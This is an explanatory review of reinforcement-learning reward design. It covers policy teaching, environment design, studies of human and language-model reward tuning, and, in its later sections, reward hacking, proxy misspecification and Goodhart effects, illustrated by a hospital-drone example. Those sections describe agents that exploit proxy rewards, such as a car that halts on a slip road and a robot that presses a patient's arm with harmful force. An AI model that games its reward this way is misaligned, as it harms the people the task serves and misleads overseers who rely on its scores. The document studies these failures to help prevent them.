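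Suppose an operator has a budget of 10 to change three habits of a contractor's drone. The first change costs 6 and is worth 9 to the operator, the second costs 5 and is worth 7, and the third costs 5 and is worth 6. The first offers the best value for money but leaves too little for either of the others, so the best choice is the second and third, which are worth 13 together. With n such changes, there are 2ⁿ combinations. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. Zhang and Parkes's method, a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state, could handle tasks with 20 states and five actions.

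Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, consider a designer who only wants to rule out certain actions in certain states. Under the new reward, every deterministic policy whose score (the expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ) is within ε of the best must avoid the forbidden actions in every state it visits. Among the rewards that achieve this, the designer wants one close to the original in Euclidean distance. She may also want the agent to keep performing well under the original reward.

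A suitable reward exists whenever at least one policy avoids the forbidden actions. The hard part is keeping the change small. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, and c any constant between 0 and 1. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish tasks in which a change of size ξ is enough from tasks that need a change larger than

ξ · √((|S| · |A|)^(1 − c))

So unless every NP problem has an efficient solution, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a change within this factor of the smallest one. When c is close to 0, the factor grows almost as fast as the square root of |S| · |A|, which is 100 for a task with 2,500 states and four actions. The result holds even if the designer doesn't care about performance.

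Finding a reward change that only rules out a few actions is harder, even though it demands less than dictating a whole policy, because many policies may be acceptable and each may need a different change. If a designer allows two actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million acceptable policies. With a single target policy, she only has to find the change for that policy. Banihashem and colleagues also give an efficient method, with guarantees, for approximating the smallest change that forces a single policy.

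The problem is easier if the designer can accept a larger change to the reward. She can delete the forbidden actions, solve the task that remains and compute a reward that forces the resulting policy, which is the best admissible one. Banihashem and colleagues use this method as a baseline. They analyse a slightly stricter problem, in which the designer picks one admissible policy and makes every near-optimal policy take the same actions in every state the chosen policy visits. An optimal solution to the stricter problem also satisfies the original problem's constraints, and its objective is worse than the original optimum by at most (ε/μ) · √(|S| · |A|). Here μ is the smallest share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state it visits.

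They then bound Φ, the size of the reward change plus λ times the performance lost, where λ is the weight on performance. If G is the gap in score between the best policy of all and the best admissible one, then

(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · G ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ) · G + (ε/μ) · √(|S| · |A|)

These bounds are easy to compute but can be very loose. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the lower bound is 1.05 times the gap, while the upper bound is 101 times the gap plus another term.

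Banihashem and colleagues also tested a local search, which starts from the best admissible policy and tries forbidding its actions one at a time to see whether another policy can be forced with a smaller change to the reward. They compared it with the baseline and with a greedy method, which picks the policy whose worst single departure from optimal behaviour loses the least reward. The table gives the objective (lower is better) in three small navigation tasks.

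| Task | Best admissible policy | Greedy method | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the edge of a cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Avoid an action that could be hacked | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Keep off the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The greedy method produced a useless policy in the cliff task, where the agent moved back and forth between the start and the cell below it. The local search did at least as well as both alternatives in every task, but keeping the reward change small sometimes lowered performance. In the second task, which had one goal worth 10 and another worth 5, the search steered the agent to the lower-valued goal because that required a smaller change.

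The smallest change is easy to find when the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can treat each state separately. She raises the reward for the best allowed action and lowers the reward for any forbidden action with a higher reward. If the drone made a single choice among its three options, with rewards of 7 for the short route, 5 for the detour and 0 for the third, the smallest change that gives the detour a lead of 0.1 would be to lower the short route to 5.95 and raise the detour to 6.05.

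### When the agent's own reward is unknown

An outsider who wants to influence an agent usually doesn't know its reward function. Watching its behaviour narrows down the possibilities but leaves the scale open. Zhang and Parkes give the example of someone who offers a five-dollar discount on a car, which has the right sign but is far too small. The solution in *Enabling Environment Design* is to learn the agent's reward by offering incentives and watching how it responds:

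1. Observe the agent's present policy and write down the inequalities that its reward must satisfy.
2. Guess a reward that satisfies them, and compute an incentive that would make an agent with that reward follow the target policy.
3. Offer the incentive. If the agent adopts the target policy, stop.
4. If it does something else, the guess was wrong. The new policy must be optimal under the agent's true reward plus the incentive, which gives more inequalities. Return to the second step.

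Suppose the drone belongs to a contractor, and the hospital knows only that the drone prefers the short route to the detour by some amount between 0 and 3. The true amount is 2. The hospital guesses 1.5, the middle of the range, and offers a reward of 1.6 for the detour. The drone keeps flying over the playground, so the amount must be at least 1.6. The middle of the remaining range is 2.3, so the hospital offers 2.4, and the drone takes the detour. A reward of 2.1 would have been enough to make the detour better by 0.1, so the hospital offered 0.3 more than it needed to, but it got the behaviour it wanted without knowing the exact amount.

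With many states, the unknown reward is a point in a space with one dimension for each state, and each failed offer cuts away part of that space. The process always ends after finitely many offers, either with a working incentive or with proof that none exists within the limits. If the guess is always the centre of mass of the remaining region, each failure removes at least 1/e of its volume, or about 37%. Zhang and Parkes use this to bound the number of rounds by

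|S| · log_b(R_max/δ), with b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58 and δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

where R_max is the largest absolute reward the agent could have. For 100 states, R_max = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1,630 rounds. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a simulation where an advertiser tried to change how a publisher arranged the links on a website, a simpler rule for choosing guesses took about 10 rounds on average, in tasks with up to 100 states.

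The method assumes that the agent responds to each offer without considering how its response will affect later offers. A contractor who realises that refusals lead to better offers could hold out for more. Zhang and Parkes claim that a simple teaching rule can still succeed with such an agent if the agent is patient enough and the available incentives can produce the target policy.

Zhang, Chen and Parkes's *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* comes closest to a general theory. It covers any change to an agent's surroundings, such as new obstacles in a robot's path or a different layout for a website. It assumes that the agent breaks ties in the worst way for the designer. The designer need not know the agent's preferences, but must know the fixed rule that turns preferences and surroundings into decisions. For a finite list of possible preferences, the guarantee on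 the number of rounds is weak. With 1,000 possibilities and a goal measured to within 1% of its range, it allows up to 1,007 rounds, which is no better than testing the possibilities one by one.

### Computing the weight of an ethical objective

Designers who add an ethical objective to an agent's own have to decide how much weight to give it. The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) automates this decision. Its method expresses a moral value as a reward, then combines that reward with the agent's own so that ethical behaviour is in the agent's best interest.

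In a task with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight always exists if "ethical" means having the highest possible ethical return. Let g be the gap in ethical return between the ethical policies and the best other deterministic policy. Let h be how much of its own return the agent gives up by following the best ethical policy instead of the policy it would otherwise choose. With any weight above h/g, an unethical policy loses more in weighted ethical return than it can gain in the agent's own return, so every optimal policy is ethical.

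The result depends on how the designer writes the ethical objective. If the drone's ethical reward is −1 for each crossing, only staying at base has the highest ethical return. The gap g is 0.1 and the sacrifice h is 7, so any weight above 70 guarantees that the drone stays at base and never delivers anything. The exact threshold, from the switching points, is 50. If the ethical reward is instead −1 for choosing a route that always crosses the playground, the detour and staying at base are equally ethical, and any weight above 2 makes the drone fly the detour.

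Rodríguez Soto's algorithm first computes part of the convex hull, which contains the policies that are optimal for some weighting of the two objectives. From these it extracts the policies that do best for the agent among the ethical ones. It then computes the weight that makes them optimal, instead of relying on a rough bound like h/g.

In the two-clinics example, no weights selected the shared route. This problem does not arise when the target is the most ethical policies, because policies that score highest on an objective always lie on the hull.

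The thesis tests the method on a conversational agent that surveys people while they play a game. The agent should collect as much information as it can but ask its questions respectfully, and it learned to do both in the redesigned environment with a simulated user. Rodríguez Soto criticises earlier work for trusting the agent to learn correctly, without a formal guarantee of ethical behaviour. The new guarantee removes only part of this reliance on learning. It establishes that ethical behaviour is optimal, but an agent that doesn't learn the optimal policy may still behave unethically.

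### Rewards for an agent that is still learning

In policy teaching, the designer evaluates a reward by the policy that is optimal under it. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also considers how the agent gets there. The thesis describes a teacher who chooses a new reward in each round k:

R_k = argmax I(R | R̄, π_T, π_(k−1))

R̄ is the original reward, π_T is the target policy, and π_(k−1) is the learner's current policy. The function I scores how much a candidate reward R would help this learner. The teacher chooses a reward R_k, the learner trains on it for a while, and the teacher then chooses again.

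Devidze wants a designed reward to leave the optimal policies unchanged, be readable by people, and help the agent learn quickly which actions are good. These goals can conflict. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged and can speed up learning, but it typically assigns a number to every state and action, which is hard for a person to check. A single reward for finishing the task is easy to read, but the agent learns nothing from it until its first success, which may come by luck.

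In one of Devidze's test tasks, an agent moves along a line and must pick up a key near the left end before going to a goal at the right end. In the thesis's first method, the teacher computes a readable reward once and uses it for every learner. In the second, the teacher keeps adjusting the reward to the learner's current policy, so learners with different initial policies receive different rewards. Both methods require a teacher who already knows the optimal policy and its values. The third method has no teacher, and the agent designs extra rewards for itself as it explores.

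In a thesis, Devidze notes that optimisation methods such as policy teaching are effective at finding rewards that enforce a chosen policy, but says it is still an open question how those rewards affect an agent's progress towards that policy while it learns.

### What the calculations take for granted

Zhang and Parkes call the assumption that the agent can plan optimally "quite fundamental" to their work, though they expect small violations to do little harm. The drone example shows how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose the drone plans only three steps ahead. The delivery at the end of the short route is within that range, but the detour takes five steps, so its first three offer only a loss of 3 and a possible crossing. Staying at base always looks better than the detour, so no playground penalty, including the computed 7, will make the drone fly it. A bonus on the first cell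 of the detour could, but at p = 3 it would have to be above 7.3, whereas a drone that plans the whole trip needs no bonus.

Like sensitivity analysis, these calculations need the transition probabilities and a complete list of states. The matrix in Ng and Russell's inequalities has a row and a column for every state. A robot arm with seven joints, each in one of 100 positions, has 10¹⁴ states before we count speeds. Banihashem and colleagues say that their algorithm applies only when the designer can list the states in a table, and they leave larger problems to future work.

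Finally, the designer must be able to state the target policy. A teacher may know which study habits a student should have, and a hospital may know which route a contractor should fly, but someone training a robot to walk can't write down the right joint movements for every position.

Singh, Lewis and Barto set out a more general reward design problem in 2009, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which needs none of this knowledge. The designer has a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments that the agent might face, and a function F that scores the agent's whole history h. The best reward is

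R* = argmax E[F(h)]

where the average is over the environments and over everything that happens as the agent learns and acts in them. The target is now a score and not a policy, and the agent can be as short-sighted or as slow to learn as it likes. Banihashem and colleagues cite later work by Sorg, Singh and Lewis on rewards that support agents with limited computing power, such as a drone that looks only three steps ahead.

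This formulation is general because it treats learning as a black box, but that also leaves the designer with no inequalities to solve. To find out how good a reward is, she has to train an agent on it and score the result. Designers usually search by trying many rewards and keeping the best. A reward with three weights and ten possible values for each has 1,000 versions. If one training run takes an hour, testing each version once takes about six weeks on a single machine, and one run may not be representative because learning is partly random. Designers therefore test only a few of the possible versions, chosen by judgement or, more recently, with the help of a language model.

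## How do designers adjust rewards in practice, and how well does it work?

Designers who choose between reward versions by judgement edit the reward, retrain the agent, watch what it does and repeat. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In the driving review, every group that described its process had also used trial and error.

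Each round of adjustment tests the reward only indirectly. The designer sees the policy that one learning algorithm, with one group of settings, produced from the reward in the environments she used. If the drone still crosses the playground after an edit, the penalty may be too small, or it may be large enough and the training too short. Raising the penalty might fix the behaviour in both cases. But if a poorly trained drone avoids the short route only when the penalty is above 50, a well-trained one will stay at base under that penalty.

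### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues studied this loop with a small task called Hungry Thirsty, adapted from the 2009 paper that set out the general reward design problem. The agent is on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. On each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

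The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, reproduces the score exactly.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward, but 97% of participants added values to guide the agent. They tried about four reward functions on average.

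Booth and colleagues tested whether each submitted reward described the task correctly by computing a near-optimal policy for it and comparing that policy's score with the best possible one. The result therefore didn't depend on the learning algorithm. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the participants had therefore written a reward that would produce the wrong behaviour in some layouts even if the agent optimised it perfectly.

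One participant chose a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. This ranking looks sensible, and the reward works when the food is three steps from the water. When the food is nine steps away, the best policy under this reward is never to eat. By a rough calculation, an agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty averages about 0.45 per step. An agent that goes to eat gets 0.5 per step on the way to the food, 1 per step for the ten or so steps until it is thirsty, and −0.05 per step on the way back. Including the trips on which it gets thirsty too early and has to turn round, it averages about 0.67 per step when the food is three steps away but only 0.41 when it is nine steps away.

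The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a positive reward for that state. In their comments, 83% of participants compared how good the situations were, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this way of choosing rewards the main cause of the invalid ones.

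### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also describe the task correctly and still work only with the algorithm used to tune it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that has memorised its training data. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns action values, and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. Then they changed one setting, ranked the rewards again and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

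The correlation between reward rankings (tau) was between 0.04 and 0.12 across three discount factors, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. For 107 rewards written by participants and tested with four algorithms, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. So a reward's rank in one set-up is almost no help in predicting its rank in another. The correlation is probably weak partly because of noise, since each ranking was based on ten training runs per reward and random variation pulls the correlation towards zero. But the largest differences were real. In a repeat with 30 runs per algorithm, one reward gave an average of about 139,000 non-hungry steps per training run with the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 with A2C.

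Overfitting was common among the participants too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a generous definition of overfitting, since four extra non-hungry steps per 200-step episode with a single algorithm were enough to count. But some of the mistakes were large. One participant gave up a reward that averaged 138,092 non-hungry steps with DDQN for one that averaged 1,031.

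Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn it. The designer can then change the second for each new algorithm and use the first to judge the result. This deals with overfitting, but the first reward still has to be valid.

### Tuning in one environment at a time

Tuning is slow partly because a single set of weights has to work in every training environment, and an edit that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine them. Their method assumes that the reward she writes for an environment M, call it R̃, probably leads to good behaviour there:

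P(R̃ | R*, M) ∝ exp(β · R*(ξ))

Here R* is the true reward, ξ is the best run under R̃, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Multiplying a starting guess by these probabilities for all the environments gives a distribution over possible true rewards. The robot then plans with the average of that distribution.

The drone's designer might write a penalty of 3 for the first hospital and 20 for a second. At the first, any penalty between 2.22 and 50 leads to the detour, so the 3 is evidence only that the true penalty is in that range. The safe route at the second requires a penalty above 10. The two penalties therefore don't conflict, and together they suggest a true value between 10 and 50.

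Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm, all recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the path they had to produce and set the reward weights with sliders. Tuning a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than tuning a single reward for all of them. It also led to 70% less regret in new environments, where regret is how much true reward the robot loses by not following the best path.

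The advantage depended on the environments. In follow-up studies on the grid, it was strongest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types, and the two methods did about equally well when each map contained two or all five. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Participants were also copying a path they could see, whereas a designer usually has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

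### Choosing what to test next

Tuning in separate environments doesn't help if none of them would reveal the mistake. Flights to the first hospital, for example, can't distinguish a penalty of 3 from one of 40. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed a method for finding more informative tests. It keeps a probability distribution over possible true rewards. It then proposes the environment, from a sample of candidates, where the designer's next revision should reduce the uncertainty most. For the drone, that environment might be the second hospital.

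Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution designed rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes among other cars and obstacles. Over four rounds, the experts received new environments that were chosen by the method, chosen at random, or ordered by how close the traffic was. The method's environments led to rewards that produced the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The method also found near misses that broke none of the rules but that the experts disliked.

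The traffic that looked hardest was often less useful, probably because the experts had already dealt with crowded roads in earlier rounds. In one case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. He and Dragan acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find such cases. It can also propose only environments that the designer's simulator can generate.

### Comparing rankings before training

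A designer can catch some mistakes in a reward function without training an agent. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau that compares how a person and a reward function rank the same trajectories, or runs. If there are no ties, it equals the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, all divided by the total number of pairs.

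Their driving example compares a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and a policy that crashes on one trip in ten. The reward ranks that policy above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start in the same way.

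Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants could see 12 trajectories that the researchers had ranked by the task's score, as a stand-in for an expert's opinion. Seeing the coefficient as well raised the share of choices that picked the reward that trained better agents from 65% to 93%, and participants reported less mental effort.

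Choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips. All participants could see which landing in a pair scored higher under their reward. After each change, six of them also saw the coefficient, which measures how closely the reward's ranking of the landings matches the expert's choices. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards touched down between the flags in 63% of landings on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

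The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from very few people. The 20% average covers five people and has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants who had it still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

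The 2026 paper therefore also trains a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. The paper proves that, when the comparisons contain no errors and the smooth version is close enough to the original, the best reward models are exactly those that rank every pair in the data as the person did. This guarantee covers only the collected pairs, but an agent that maximises the resulting reward searches for runs with the highest return, which may be unlike anything in the data.

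### Letting a language model run the loop

Since 2023, researchers have also automated the loop. In Eureka, an influential early system, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains an agent on each and keeps the reward whose agent scores best on the task. The language model then receives statistics on how the value of each term in that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example in which Eureka wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. The resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

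An agent can get a high task score without doing the task as intended. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package, and the task score counted this as success. The paper's system splits the instruction into subtasks. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, then uses videos of each agent to rate its performance on every subtask from 0 to 1. The system keeps the reward with the highest average rating and revises it using the model's explanations of what went wrong.

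On four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent matched Eureka's success rate and followed the instructions more closely. However, another vision-language model judged instruction-following, so the second result depends on the same kind of judgement the system optimises.

Systems of this type use different scores to select which rewards survive. REvolve keeps several separate groups of rewards and combines the better ones. Another system designs rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo.

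| System | What ranks the rewards | What guides the next revision |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The task's own score | That score, and statistics on each reward term |
| REvolve | People's choices between videos | People's written criticism |
| Gran Turismo system | A language model's choices, based on descriptions of video clips | A person's feedback on the winner |
| Reward Design Agent | A vision-language model's ratings of subtasks | The model's explanations of failures |

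*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such systems on 21 simulated robot tasks. The same language model wrote all the rewards, and all but one of the systems trained 40 agents per search. A version of REvolve that used automatic scores instead of people's choices did best overall, and the others had no consistent order. Of 30 design choices tested separately, four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback and judging each agent at the point in training when its return was highest.

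More complicated ideas often made little difference. R*, another of the six systems, inserts a term from one earlier reward into another, but it did not clearly outperform the others. The researchers also tested different ways to use a budget of 16 rewards, with either larger batches or more rounds of revision. The choice hardly mattered on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but on three of the harder ones, revising the rewards over several rounds worked better than writing all 16 at once.

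The search improved the agents without making the rewards more similar to the ones people had written for the same tasks. How similar a reward was to the human-written one had almost no relation to how well the agent did. This fits with Booth and colleagues' finding that a good score depends on the combination of reward and algorithm. Each group of tasks used only one learning algorithm, so the comparison can't show whether the best rewards would work with another.

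### What a high score leaves open

For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of the trained agents and rated how well each completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores on simple robot-arm tasks (rank correlation 0.78), but much less well for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). In nine of the 67 humanoid clips, the agent earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged the movement in all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

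Replacing the benchmark score with a vision-language model's rating doesn't solve this, because force and speed are hard to judge from video. The model's ratings differed most from the benchmark scores for the best-scoring agents, by about 0.42 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings therefore guide a search less reliably as its agents improve.

None of these systems offers a guarantee beyond testing. Most of the checks before training only confirm that the reward code runs. CARD, another of the six systems, can also check whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures, but this has the same limits as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. While developing their own system, the researchers tried checking that each reward gave more to a scripted expert than to an agent acting at random. They dropped this check because it rejected none of about 600 rewards.

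After training, agents are judged on a small number of runs. When a vision-language model was the judge in the 2026 comparison, it saw three runs of each agent. An agent that fails half the time will produce three good runs in a row one time in eight, so a search that trains 40 agents has many chances to select one that was only lucky. More runs would reduce the role of luck, but the judge had only video, which would still not have shown the force on the patient's arm.

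## What goes wrong when the agent has to learn from the changed reward?

Sensitivity analysis and policy teaching both assume that the agent finds the best policy under its new reward. An agent that learns from experience sees only the situations it visits, and when training ends it keeps whatever policy it has. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, note that deep reinforcement learning often gives highly random and suboptimal results. Two agents trained on the same reward can therefore behave differently.

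### One reward, two different drones

Suppose the playground penalty is p = 3 and the drone has to learn its returns by trying each option once. After that, it always takes the one that returned most. The short route returns 4 and staying at base returns 0. The detour returns 5 on most flights, but only 2 on the one flight in ten when the wind blows the drone over the playground. Nine drones out of ten settle on the detour. The tenth is blown over the playground on its only test flight and takes the short route from then on, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate of the detour.

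Raising the penalty doesn't help. When wind spoils the detour, the return is 5 − p, which is always 2 less than the short route's 7 − p, so one drone in ten rejects the detour at any penalty. More test flights would solve the problem, but that changes the training, not the reward. Practical algorithms keep exploring, but they can't try everything in a large task.

The random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run, can change what an agent learns. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents to control self-driving cars in simulated traffic, using five seeds for each set-up. One set-up had a median score of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600. With only five agents, a spread that large means that at least one scored far below the median, although all five had the same reward and algorithm.

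A better optimiser can also change the behaviour even if the reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to turn cartwheels and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Reward hacking happens when an agent optimises an imperfect proxy reward and does badly under the true reward, the one that captures what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a designer can rule it out. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

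J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

So switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Whether such a pair exists depends on the environment and on which policies are allowed. If the designer wants a penalty of 3, the drone's original reward is hackable, because the short route has a higher return than the detour without the penalty (7 against 5) but a lower return with it (4 against 4.7).

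Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. In an example from the same paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans the same rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

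The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Suppose the robot instead cleans all three rooms on 40% of days and nothing on the others. Its average proxy return is 0.8 and its average true return is 1.2, so this policy is worse than cleaning only the attic under the proxy but better under the true reward.

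The same construction works in general. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every return between theirs, so any policy π has the same proxy return as one mixture and the same true return as another. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other. So the rewards are unhackable only if the two mixtures coincide for every π, in which case both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

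This argument lets the agent pick a policy at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomise separately at every step. It also holds when we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But with a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

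A designer who edits a reward therefore has this guarantee only if the new reward ranks every policy exactly as she would. But a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, since the definition counts pairs of policies that training may never reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict. One of its results compares only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy under the repaired reward.

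### Stronger agents and lower true rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic study of how often agents hack their rewards, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the agents on a separate true reward. To vary how capable the agents were, they changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

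| Task | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Behaviour changed suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway among simulated human drivers. The true reward was based on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it left the passengers in the stopped car unable to continue their journey.

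Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Longer training on one of the Riverraid proxies first raised the true reward and then lowered it. When a traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same while its true reward fell.

Some of these results depend on what counts as the true reward. In the COVID-19 task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because the researchers had included a political penalty for acting before the public could see signs of infection. In the insulin task, they treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with these roles reversed. The traffic results are more convincing, because clearly nobody wanted a car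 that never leaves the slip road.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they tested was close to chance on at least one task.

### Small errors in a learned reward

A designer can train a model to predict people's judgements and use its predictions as the reward, instead of writing a reward by hand. Designers usually test such a model by measuring its average error on data similar to its training data. Even when that error is low, the policy that is best under the learned reward can have high regret, meaning that it earns much less true return than the best possible policy.

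Suppose the drone's reward model learns from 1,000 rated flights, of which 990 took the detour and 10 took the short route. The true return is 4.7 for the detour and 4 for the short route. The model predicts the detour's return correctly but doesn't account for the playground, so it predicts 7 for the short route. Its average error over the rated flights is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. A drone that maximises the predicted return flies the short route every time and gets 0.7 less per flight than it would from the detour. If only one rated flight in 10,000 had taken the short route, the average error would be 0.0003, but the loss per flight would be the same.

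The average error weights each action by its share of the data, but the optimised policy picks the actions with the highest predicted returns, including any that the model overrates. With any nonzero average error, however small, the model's prediction for a rare enough action can be wrong by enough to mislead the agent.

There is a guarantee if the data cover everything. Suppose every combination of state and action makes up at least a share d of the data. An average error of ε then means that no single reward is wrong by more than ε/d. By the earlier result for edits of a given size, the regret is at most

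2ε / (d(1 − γ))

With 10,000 equally common combinations and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a regret of less than 1 would require an average error below 0.0000005, which few designers could achieve.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature that people's recorded preferences happen to favour. In one of its examples, optimising the learned reward makes acceptable results less common, even though the reward seemed predictive in training.

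### Why optimising a proxy helps at first

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means that the true return rises early in training and falls later.

Suppose the designer wants a penalty of 6 for each crossing but has left it out of the reward. The short route, the detour and staying at base then have proxy returns of 7, 5 and 0, and true returns of 1, 4.4 and 0. A drone that chooses at random has an average true return of 1.8. Lowering the temperature α in the entropy formula makes the drone optimise harder. Its average true return is 2.06 at α = 4.5, 1.40 at α = 1, and 1 with no randomness. At first, the main effect of lowering α is that the drone stays at base less often, which raises both returns. After that, most of the change comes from replacing detours with short routes.

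Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this pattern with geometry:

1. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and moving that way raises the return fastest.
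2. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside it and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true return rises too.
3. When the path hits a face, it can't go straight on, so it turns and runs along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return. That direction may lower the true return.

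With each turn, the proxy return rises more slowly for the distance covered. This gives a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, she should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ‖R_proxy‖

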